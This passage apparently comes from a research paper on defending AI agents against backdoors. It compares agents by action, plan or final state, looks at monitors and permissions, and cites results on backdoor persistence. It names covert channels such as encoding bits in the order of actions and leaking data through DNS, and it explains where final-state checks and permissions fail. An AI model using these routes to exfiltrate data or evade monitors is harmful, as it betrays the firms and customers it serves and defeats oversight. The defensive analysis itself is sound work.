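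Real steps are not independent. Abstentions would probably cluster at points where honest agents tend to disagree, so some kinds of task would fail repeatedly while others rarely failed. The bound on risk is a sum over steps, so it holds without independence, provided the safe models remain safe whatever has happened so far, including after steps where Eve influenced the choice among acceptable actions.

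### Plans, actions and final states

An agent's output has more structure than a letter, which gives the defender some choice about what the canonical distribution should describe.

The defender could compare agents one action at a time. Two honest agents may explain a payment in different words and still issue the same command, with the same invoice number and amount. If the defender ignores the explanation and compares only the command, agreement becomes common again. Kalai and colleagues point out that agreement and overlap are the same thing for any yes-or-no decision. When the list of possible actions is short, the defender can also estimate each model's probabilities by sampling it repeatedly, without adding up the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that lead to an action. The defender can take a majority vote too, as with a classifier.

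Every part of the format has to be narrow. An action that sends an email includes the body of the email, which brings back every difficulty of free text. The order of actions can also carry information. Five customer lookups can run in 120 different orders, enough to encode almost 7 bits, unless the defender always runs them in alphabetical order.

The defender could also compare plans. Several models would each list the tools they would use before reading any web page or email, and the defender would make the agent follow the chosen plan. A trigger on a web page could not then add a step, although it might still change an account number within one. A trigger in the user's request could affect the plan itself. Many tasks are also hard to plan this way. For example, an agent can't know which invoices to pay until it has read the email that lists them.

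Comparing final states would allow for different routes to the same result. Huang and colleagues already measure success this way, by checking the state of a simulated system after the agent finishes. But copying a customer's details to an outside server changes nothing in the firm's own database, so a defence that compared only that database's final state could not distinguish the leaking agent from a clean one.

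### Permissions and short action lists

Some evidence suggests that agents may be easier to protect than chatbots. *SilentCall* argues that an agent's reply doesn't prove what it did, so a monitor should check its actions. The paper's monitor does this without access to the model. In the tests, it caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless cases. If that rate applied independently to each tool call, a task with 40 calls would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm.

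A firm can set permissions without judging whether a call looks malicious. If it blocks all connections to outside servers, the agent can't send data to Eve's server, whether or not the agent has a backdoor. This is a very simple form of oblivious mitigation. It works whatever the trigger is, but only if the firm blocks every route, and some are easy to overlook. The attack in *Model-as-a-Trojan* leaks data through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

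Boisvert and colleagues agree that an attacker can use only the actions a system accepts, since the system rejects anything else as an error. But they point out that an attacker who loses access to outside servers could still delete data, change permissions or email confidential material through an approved account. A short list of actions may at least make the harm easier to spot. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

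Permissions are least useful when an agent can do harm while carrying out the action the user asked for. A shopping agent has to be able to buy shoes, so no permission stops it from favouring one brand. A coding agent needs permission to write code, including the function that returns files from a shared folder, even if it writes that function insecurely. Brand bias can also be hard to train away. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted brand recommendations and other subtle behaviour in chat models, and the attacks often still succeeded more than 60% of the time after standard defences such as fine-tuning and pruning.
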